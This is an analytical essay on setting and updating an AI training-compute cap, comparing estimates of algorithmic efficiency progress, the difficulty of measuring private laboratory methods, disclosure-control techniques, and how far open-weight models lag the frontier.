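In 2025 Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, estimated catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the least compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. He used models released between 2023 and 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At scores five points apart, he identified the models that had reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models to show how quickly the minimum compute was falling.

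The median of these lines fell 16-fold a year, and individual lines ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Weighting the lines by how informative Scher judged them gave 57-fold, and Barnett uses 60-fold as the top of the range of published estimates. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

One pair of models shows why he thinks threefold is too slow. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model got better results with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year.

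*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method to check its main results. That method gives a central estimate of a tenfold gain a year, with individual cases ranging from 2- to 400-fold, according to Epoch AI. The dataset was too small to test whether the gains depended on scale.

The next table applies each rate to a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years |
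|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained public recipes, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of released models | 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP |

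After only two years, the loosest cap in the table would be more than 1,000 times the strictest.

These estimates disagree partly because they include different things. Ho and colleagues considered only pretraining, while Scher's scores also reflect post-training. Patel and Han left out post-training, artificial training text and newly collected data, and used the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) throughout. They also think many improvements need larger runs or longer documents to show their full benefit. Their estimate of 1.57-fold a year is therefore probably too low for public progress as a whole.

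### Objections to the catch-up estimate

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and Scher's strongest critic, argued that a few wasteful models had distorted the result. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary, the next one looks like a great advance in efficiency. He suspected Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that these models did not drive the result, but he still thought the change in the average was significant and preferred the median.

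The problem is clear in Scher's data, where Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Many leading models are also missing because their developers haven't disclosed enough for a reliable compute estimate. If a missing model reached a score earlier and with less compute, the measured fall in compute starts too high.

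Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions can leak into the training text. Both would raise scores more than general ability. Scher accepted these as important limitations. An agency could guard against them by keeping its test secret and writing new questions of the same difficulty, but developers would then have to trust a test they could not inspect.

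*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled from its main analysis, because their training compute leaves out the compute that went into the teacher model. Scher would include them because, he argues, developers can normally use existing models to help train new ones, and outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled.

For a cap, Scher's approach makes sense up to a point. Strong models that already exist would remain available as teachers after a cap took effect, so a regulator who ignored distillation would underestimate what developers could do below the cap. But Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher level possible. Once small models had caught up with the best available teacher, distillation would bring no further progress. If the regulator kept dividing the cap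 by the catch-up rate after that, the cap would become stricter than necessary to hold back more capable models.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, present a similar difficulty. Shah objected that they need less compute in training but more each time they are used, so a fall in training compute no longer means an equal fall in total cost. Scher replied that using a model is usually cheap compared with the budget of someone who wants to cause harm, and cited a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His reply is persuasive for a cap on dangerous abilities, but would be less so if a regulator cared about economic competition between developers.

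By the end of the exchange, Scher and Shah were fairly close, and Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Their central forecasts imply that the compute needed would fall 20-fold and about 13-fold, respectively.

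The date has passed, but neither appears to have published a result. Settling the forecast would require a reliable compute estimate for the model trained with the least compute, and a score on the same version of the index. Scher expected the index's benchmarks to change over time, so a score of 65 in 2026 could mean something different from a 65 in 2025. A legal cap would need a test whose scores stay comparable from year to year.

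Scher's method also measures the best public recipe only indirectly. A company may release a model without revealing the data or methods behind it, and some models in the dataset, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are entirely proprietary. To track public methods, an agency could count only models that outsiders can reproduce. It could still use the wider comparison as a warning. If new models regularly matched old ones with far less compute than the agency's own experiments predicted, either the agency had missed a public technique or developers were using private ones.

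### A recipe that nobody uses

The best public recipe may be one that only the agency has tried. If researchers have published 20 techniques that a developer can either use or leave out, there are more than a million possible combinations, and no developer has tried most of them. Patel and Han tested 49 combinations of model recipe and data, including some that mixed different years, such as GPT-2's design with 2025 data. They chose recipes and datasets to represent each year and do not claim to have found the best ones.

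An agency could search harder, but its result would depend on how much it spent. Spending more might uncover a better combination and lower the cap, even though no developer had become more efficient. Publishing the recipe would let developers check the index and adopt the recipe, but it would also help anyone training models illegally. If the agency kept it secret, developers would have to accept a lower cap based on an experiment they could not repeat.

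A combination that works in small runs may also fail in large ones. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Even in their small experiment, their version of GPT-3 became unstable on one dataset. Other improvements, such as FlashAttention, make training faster without reducing the number of operations, so they shouldn't affect an index that adjusts a cap on FLOP.

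A more cautious rule would count only complete recipes that somebody has published and used to train a model of a reasonable size. Developers could then see which recipe set the index, and the agency could verify it by repeating a smaller version. But a skilled developer could still exceed the target without any secret techniques, by combining published ones more effectively than any complete public recipe does.

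### When publication moves the index

An index of public methods rises when somebody publishes a technique, which may be years after a company began to use it. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading companies regularly find improvements that make training more efficient, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. If a company published a tenfold improvement that worked with the existing public recipe, the cap would fall by 90% at the next revision, even though the company had become no more efficient.

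In the earlier worked example, a cap based on the best public recipe, with an efficiency of 10, let a leader with an efficiency of 30 reach three times the target. If the leader published everything, the index would rise to 30, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the leader could reach only the target. It would lose two-thirds of its permitted effective compute, as well as the commercial advantage it gave away by publishing.

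Among other developers, one that already used the old public recipe could adopt the new one and stay at the target. One that lacked the staff or data to change its methods would drop to a third of the target because another company decided to publish.

If leading developers instead stopped publishing, the index would rise only as fast as outsiders made or rediscovered improvements. Private methods would continue to advance, so the cap would become steadily looser for the developers with the best secrets. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary and that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

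The agency would also have to define what counts as public. A paper might describe a technique but omit the settings that make it work, or a company might release a model's parameters but not its training data. Released parameters can be especially important because anyone can use the model to help train another, a technique called distillation. If the agency included distillation from such a model in its public recipe, one release could raise the index sharply. If it didn't, developers could use distillation to train much stronger models under the cap than the index implied.

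## Tracking a leading laboratory's private methods

An index of public recipes misses whatever a company keeps secret. To hold the most efficient developer to the target, a regulator has to estimate what a leading laboratory can do in private. It could compare the laboratory's released models with everyone else's, or examine the laboratory's own records.

### Estimating efficiency from released models

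Mertens and colleagues worked from outside. Their 809 language models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and calculated training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. They then fitted an equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period term + developer term + remainder

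The log-odds of a score *y* is the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), where *y* has been corrected for random guessing. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. The period term measures how much better a period's models scored than models from the first year of the data, at the same compute. The developer term measures how much better one company's models scored than those of small developers. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

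Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so a developer term of 0.789 is worth a tenfold increase in compute. In general:

compute multiplier = 10^(term / 0.789)

DeepSeek's term is 0.282, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. Microsoft's is 1.407, which gives a multiplier of about 60. For the cap, these multipliers are efficiencies, with the small developers' methods as the starting method.

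The next table converts all ten developer terms, with ranges based on the published standard errors. The last column comes from a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' 122 models.

| Developer | Multiplier relative to small developers | Rough 95% range | Larger models only, relative to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 | – |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 | 1 |
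| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 | 0.4 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 | 1.9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 | 0.1 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 | 0.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 | 0.8 |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank as the most efficient developers, but OpenAI made the highest-scoring model, GPT-4.5. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighs even a 61-fold advantage in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, despite finding large differences in efficiency between developers. A regulator who tracked OpenAI's efficiency because it had the best model would set a cap almost six times as high as a regulator who tracked Microsoft's.

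Among larger models, though, OpenAI appears 3.3 times as efficient as Microsoft, and xAI leads. A cap matters most for large training runs, so these figures are probably more relevant, but they rest on only 61 models.

The last period's term for progress that all developers shared converts to a 7.5-fold gain over the first period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold trend that Scher and colleagues use. But the term for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, was already slightly higher than the last period's, so an index based on these terms would have jumped nearly eightfold and then stopped rising. For the ten major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold and could not be distinguished from no gain.

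The spread within companies is 41-fold between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after controlling for compute, period and developer. This is larger than the gap between most pairs of laboratories.

### How far to trust the outside estimates

The estimates are least certain for the companies a regulator would most want to track. OpenAI's multiplier could be anything from 0.2 to 550, so with a target of 10^25 FLOP, a cap that followed OpenAI could be as high as 5 × 10^25 or as low as 1.8 × 10^22. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. These companies have few models in the data, and nearly all of them used far more compute than the typical model, so a small change in the compute coefficient greatly changes the companies' estimated efficiency.

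The narrow ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are also somewhat suspect. Mertens and colleagues calculate standard errors by treating each developer's models as one cluster, which tends to understate the error in a term that applies to only one cluster.

Compute is another weak point. Many companies don't disclose how they train their models, so for 16 of them Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. An error in compute changes the efficiency estimate by the same factor, so if a model used a tenth of the estimated compute, it was ten times as efficient as it appears.

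GPT-4.5 shows how much an efficiency estimate can depend on the compute estimate. The dataset lists its training compute as about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. It scored 2.5 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. Extra compute contributes 2.9, and shared progress and OpenAI's developer term together add another 1.0. GPT-4.5's own remainder subtracts 1.3, equivalent to a 44-fold loss of efficiency. If OpenAI had actually used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1 and most of the apparent loss would disappear. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI models, and compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier. That supports their general finding, but it can't correct the efficiency figure for a laboratory whose compute outsiders don't know.

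Even estimates based on public details can be wrong. The appendix gives DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^25, which is what the formula gives if one counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters. Counting only the parameters it uses for each token gives the much lower figure cited earlier and would make the model look about 18 times as efficient. DeepSeek's last place in the table may therefore be due in large part to how the researchers counted parameters.

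They also leave out the compute that went into teacher models. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with a 50th of the compute of the first model to reach that score. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Both companies' multipliers are therefore likely to reflect some compute that their totals leave out.

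On MATH Level 5, a different test made up of hard competition problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics.

A more basic problem for a regulator who has to revise a cap every year is that the equation gives each developer one fixed term for the whole two and a half years, because the data are too thin to show how any one company's efficiency changed. The data also end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. Nor does a developer term separate secret methods from published ones that rivals haven't adopted. The study is good evidence that developers differ enough to affect a cap, but a regulator could not use it to set one.

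### What METR saw inside Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their pretraining loss curves, but most of the evidence on private methods stays inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an inspection might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

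METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The information Anthropic shared included measurements of pretraining and of reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from graded attempts), the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

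METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

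These figures measure growth in capability, but setting a cap requires an estimate of growth in efficiency. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which suggests that efficiency was growing faster. For a rough estimate, suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute was growing twelvefold a year before the acceleration, as in the industry estimates given earlier. If capability now grows twice as fast, effective compute must grow 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year. If capability grows only 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about eightfold a year.

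These results are only illustrations, because neither starting rate comes from Anthropic and scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with training efficiency. But the difference between the rates matters, since over one year a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 at the higher rate and to 1.2 × 10^24 at the lower one.

METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that bear directly on this question, but Anthropic redacted them. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also redacted important intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Together, the redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers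 know roughly what is missing.

Full access would not have produced a precise number either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

To get an efficiency figure, an inspector could ask the laboratory to use its own computers to run the retraining experiment described earlier, comparing its current methods with the starting recipe. The inspector would need to take only the ratio away. However, the laboratory could leave out its best technique, and it would have a reason to do so if the result lowered its cap.

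METR's position also shows why voluntary access would be a poor basis for a legal limit. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A regulator would need a legal right to the records and enough technical staff to notice what was missing from them.

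### How a published cap exposes its reference

The cap can reveal the leading laboratory's efficiency even if an inspector keeps every document confidential. Developers have to know the cap to obey it. If they also know the target, they can divide the target by the cap to calculate that efficiency. In the earlier worked example, dividing the target of 10^25 by the cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency of 30.

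Keeping the target secret would hide how efficient the leading laboratory is, but changes in the cap would still reveal how much its efficiency had improved. If the cap fell from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP while the target stayed the same, every rival would learn that the leader had become five times as efficient since the last revision.

A rival would learn from this that a large improvement was possible and roughly when someone had found it, but not the technique itself. That could give it reason to keep looking and, combined with gossip and job changes, perhaps suggest where to look. Anthropic seems to limit disclosure at about this point. It let METR publish that its models were improving about twice as fast, but removed the estimates of algorithmic progress. An efficiency index tied to Anthropic would publish the kind of figure the company chose to withhold.

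### How statistical agencies protect individual firms

National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish a total to which only a few companies contribute. The current edition of the Centre of Excellence on SDC's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), developed with help from offices in eight European countries, explains how to prevent published figures from revealing confidential ones. Its chapter on business totals, *Magnitude tabular data*, describes three common tests for deciding when a figure is unsafe to publish.

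The simplest rule is to require a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If only one mining company operates in a region, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If there are two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to get the other's.

Adding contributors doesn't conceal a firm's figure if that firm dominates the total. If a single mine accounts for 99% of the turnover and fifty tiny firms share the rest, readers can still estimate the mine's turnover closely from the total. A dominance rule therefore treats a total as unsafe when its largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it.

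The chapter prefers a third test, the p% rule, which is based on how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution. Suppose the total is 100,000 and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The second firm can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest contributes at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. A rule based only on the largest firm's share could pass this total as safe. Under the p% rule, a total is unsafe if the amount left after removing the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest.

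Statistical agencies usually leave a figure out of a published table if it could reveal a firm's private data. They may then have to leave out a safe figure too, because a reader could otherwise work out the missing one by subtracting the rest from the total. According to *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), the US National Agricultural Statistics Service could publish such a figure only with the firm's written permission. Otherwise, it withheld the figure or combined it with others.

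An index that follows one laboratory fails the simplest of these tests because it has a single contributor, so a statistical agency would not publish it without the laboratory's consent. But a regulator can't leave the cap blank, and if it needed the laboratory's consent to lower the cap, the laboratory could block any reduction it disliked. Statistical agencies also keep the exact value of *p* secret so that readers can't use it to estimate hidden figures. That secrecy would be hard to maintain in a law that has to explain how officials set the limit.

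### Rounding, delay, pooling and secrecy

The easiest way to blur the index is to round it, for example to 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. If the regulator rounded down, the leader could exceed the target by a factor of just over three. Rounding up would keep the leader within the target, but could hold it to less than a third of that level and other laboratories to even less. Rivals would also learn something whenever the index changed. If the regulator rounded up, a change from 10 to 30 would mean that the leader's efficiency had just passed 10.

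Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models illustrates what a coarse public figure can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) recounts that the public version put the speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version's central estimate was just below two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. After reviewing the private version, METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A rounded index would likewise be least informative when the true figure is close to a step.

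Delaying the use of a laboratory's figures protects its information until it is less valuable, but lets the laboratory exceed the target. If the regulator used year-old figures and the leader's efficiency tripled every year, the leader could reach three times the target. At tenfold annual growth it could reach ten times the target, or about three times with a six-month delay. The regulator could adjust the old figures for expected growth, but METR's findings suggest that such forecasts can be badly wrong. In the illustration above, a regulator who assumed threefold growth when the true rate was 36-fold would let the leader reach twelve times the target.

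A regulator who relied on public releases would be looking at methods that the laboratory had already improved. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent internal models.

Pooling means averaging the efficiencies of several laboratories. If three laboratories have efficiencies of 30, 20 and 10, their mean is 20. With a target of 10^25 FLOP, the cap would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the leader could reach 1.5 times the target, a modest excess. The mean has three contributors, which meets the usual minimum. It would also pass the p% rule for any *p* up to 33, because removing the two largest contributions leaves 10, a third of the leader's efficiency.

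But the laboratories know more about one another than a statistical agency might assume. The second laboratory knows that its own efficiency is 20 and that the other two add up to 40. If the best public recipe has an efficiency of 10, it can also guess that neither rival is below that, which would put the leader between 20 and 30. If the leader later doubled its efficiency to 60 while the others stayed the same, the mean would rise to 30, and each of the others would know that its rivals' combined efficiency had risen by 30.

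Using the median would be worse for secrecy in one respect, because the median of three laboratories' efficiencies is the middle laboratory's own figure. Rivals might not know whose figure it was, but the middle laboratory would recognise it and learn that it had one competitor ahead and one behind. Using the maximum would publish the leader's efficiency.

Adding laboratories to the average hides each one's efficiency better and usually puts the mean further below the leader's. The regulator could correct for this by also dividing the cap by a fixed safety margin. With a margin of 2, the leader in the example would be held to three-quarters of the target and could exceed the target only if its efficiency rose above twice the mean. A margin fixed in advance reveals nothing new about the leader. Of the methods that leave the cap public, pooling with a margin seems the best compromise, though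 it requires inspections at several companies instead of one.

The last option is to keep both the index and the general limit confidential. Developers would submit each planned run, and the regulator would approve or refuse it. Officials could use their best estimate without blurring it. But a developer could find the limit by submitting runs of different sizes. If it already knew the limit to within a factor of ten, six answers would narrow it to within about 4%. The regulator could discourage this by restricting or charging for applications, but companies would still have to plan expensive training runs without knowing whether they were legal.

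Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, argued in a reply the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent the company from sharing it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December.

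A similar arrangement could work for an index within one country, with a committee or a second technical body checking the regulator's figures confidentially. It would be much harder under an agreement such as the MIRI draft. If the most efficient laboratory were American, Chinese officials would have to accept cuts to their own developers' cap based on that laboratory's records. Letting them inspect the records would give the most valuable information to the government most likely to pass it to a competitor.

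## Tracking typical practice

A regulator can find the median developer's efficiency without knowing any leading laboratory's exact efficiency. It only has to know that the leader is in the upper half, because the leader's distance above the median doesn't affect the median. This avoids much of the secrecy problem that comes with tracking a frontier laboratory. But "typical practice" is undefined until the regulator chooses which developers to count.

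### Which population

The regulator could count every published model, every developer, only the developers able to train near the cap, or only those that publish their methods.

The choice of which models to count can change the result enormously. Mertens and colleagues drew most of their 809 models from a public leaderboard that listed more than 4,000, keeping those whose training compute they could work out. Only 122 of the 809 came from the ten major developers. The least compute needed to score 15% on the main test fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Those figures describe the models that needed the least compute, but a median would depend just as much on which models were counted.

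A count of all published models would consist mostly of variants, because many developers take a base model that someone else has pretrained and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular use). In the same data, 770 leaderboard models are built on 211 base models. The researchers gave each variant the training compute of its base model, so a popular base model is counted many times.

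Counting developers instead of models avoids this problem, but many developers train models far smaller than the cap allows. In the data, models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Since efficiency can depend on scale, the smallest developers' methods may be a poor guide to what anyone could achieve at the cap.

Developers able to train near the cap are probably the most sensible population to track, because the cap restricts nobody else. But who belongs to this group depends on the cap. A run a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the chips for the same time, so each cut to the cap brings in developers with less money. If they are also less efficient, median efficiency falls and the cap rises again. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the membership rule at the start, for example by counting every developer that has completed a run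 of at least 10^24 FLOP.

Developers that publish their methods would be the easiest to check, but there are very few of them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. The best-known Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, are open-weight. Most open-source models come from research groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and EleutherAI (Pythia). Nvidia falls in between because it releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

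Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. With the weights alone, a regulator can test a model but can't retrain it by the same method. The regulator may not even be able to calculate the model's efficiency, which depends on training compute. Epoch AI's table of models gives no training compute for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, two leading open-weight models from early 2026.

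### When the median moves but nobody has improved

Suppose five developers have efficiencies of 30, 10, 5, 4 and 2, and the target is again 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The next table shows what happens when two small developers with an efficiency of 2 join them, and when the two most efficient developers stop reporting.

| Change | Efficiencies in the population | Median | Cap | Leader's maximum, as a multiple of the target |
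|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 10, 5, 4, 2 | 5 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 |
| Two small developers enter | 30, 10, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 |
| The top two stop reporting | 5, 4, 2 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 |
| Both | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 |

No developer's efficiency changes between the first row and the last, yet the cap rises 2.5-fold. The cap falls when the least efficient developers leave. If the developers with efficiencies of 4 and 2 closed down, the median would rise to 10 and the cap would halve. The developer with an efficiency of 5 could then reach only half the target, simply because two less efficient competitors had closed.

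Companies change how much they publish, often for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Meta appeared to be giving up open weights at that time, but by October Lambert listed its Muse Spark Open among the downloadable models. If the population included only open developers, each of these decisions could move the cap.

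A regulator could avoid most of this by following the same developers from year to year and raising the index only by their median growth. In the example that growth is zero, so the cap would stay at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. But a developer that stops reporting would also drop out of this comparison, along with any improvements it makes later. The regulator could require every developer to report. For a median level, it would need only enough detail to tell whether a secretive company belongs in the more or the less efficient half, which is much less than it would need to use that company as the reference.

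### The median model and the median developer

Suppose one developer releases seven models with an efficiency of 3, and two others release one model each, with efficiencies of 10 and 30. The median efficiency is 3 across models but 10 across developers. With the same target, the cap would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it tracked the median model and 10^24 FLOP if it tracked the median developer.

The median developer is the better choice for a cap on what developers can do, because releasing more models doesn't make a company more typical. However, the regulator then needs a single efficiency figure for each company, and that figure would be easy to dispute because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within companies. A developer's most efficient large model is probably the best guide, since small or specialised models may not show what it could achieve with a training run at the cap.

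### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most of the evidence on developers behind the frontier is about how far behind they are in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a benchmark index designed for comparisons over time. He counts the days since the release of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

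Epoch AI's latest general estimate is that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples.

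That test is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress at that pace.

The lag also depends on which abilities the benchmarks cover and whether developers can see the questions in advance. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also thinks public scores overstate open models' abilities, and he expects a lag of six to nine months to continue. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch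 AI's index for that field. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months.

All of these estimates concern the best open-weight models. The median developer, in almost any population a regulator might choose, must be further behind.

### Converting a lag into an efficiency ratio

Suppose the leader and a follower use the same amount of training compute, and the follower has now reached the capability that the leader had some time ago. The follower is then as efficient as the leader was at that time, so the efficiency ratio between them is:

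leader's efficiency / follower's efficiency = (yearly growth in the leader's efficiency)^(lag in years)

A lag of four months is a third of a year, so if efficiency grows threefold a year, the ratio is the cube root of 3, or about 1.4. If it grows 20-fold, the ratio is about 2.7. The next table applies the formula to four lags, the last of which is the middle of the range for private benchmarks.

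| Lag | Ratio if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 2.3 | 5.6 | 9.5 |

If the follower were the reference, the ratio would be the multiple of the target that the leader could reach.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The 20-fold rate, from Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is probably too high for this purpose. It describes catch-up progress, which may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from stronger models and know in advance that a result is possible. The formula requires the growth rate of the leader's own efficiency, and Epoch AI's best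 guess of tenfold may be closer to that.

### Why the conversion is unsafe

The assumption of equal compute is usually false. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower matches an older model with less compute, it is more efficient than the leader was then, and the ratio needs a correction:

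corrected ratio = ratio from the lag × (follower's training compute / training compute of the older model)

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, shows how much correcting for training compute can matter. Raschka puts it 130 days behind OpenAI's first o1 models. If efficiency triples each year, that lag would make OpenAI 1.5 times as efficient as DeepSeek. But Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Dividing by ten lowers the ratio to 0.15, which would make DeepSeek almost seven times as efficient as OpenAI. Even if efficiency grew 20-fold each year, DeepSeek would be more than three times as efficient.

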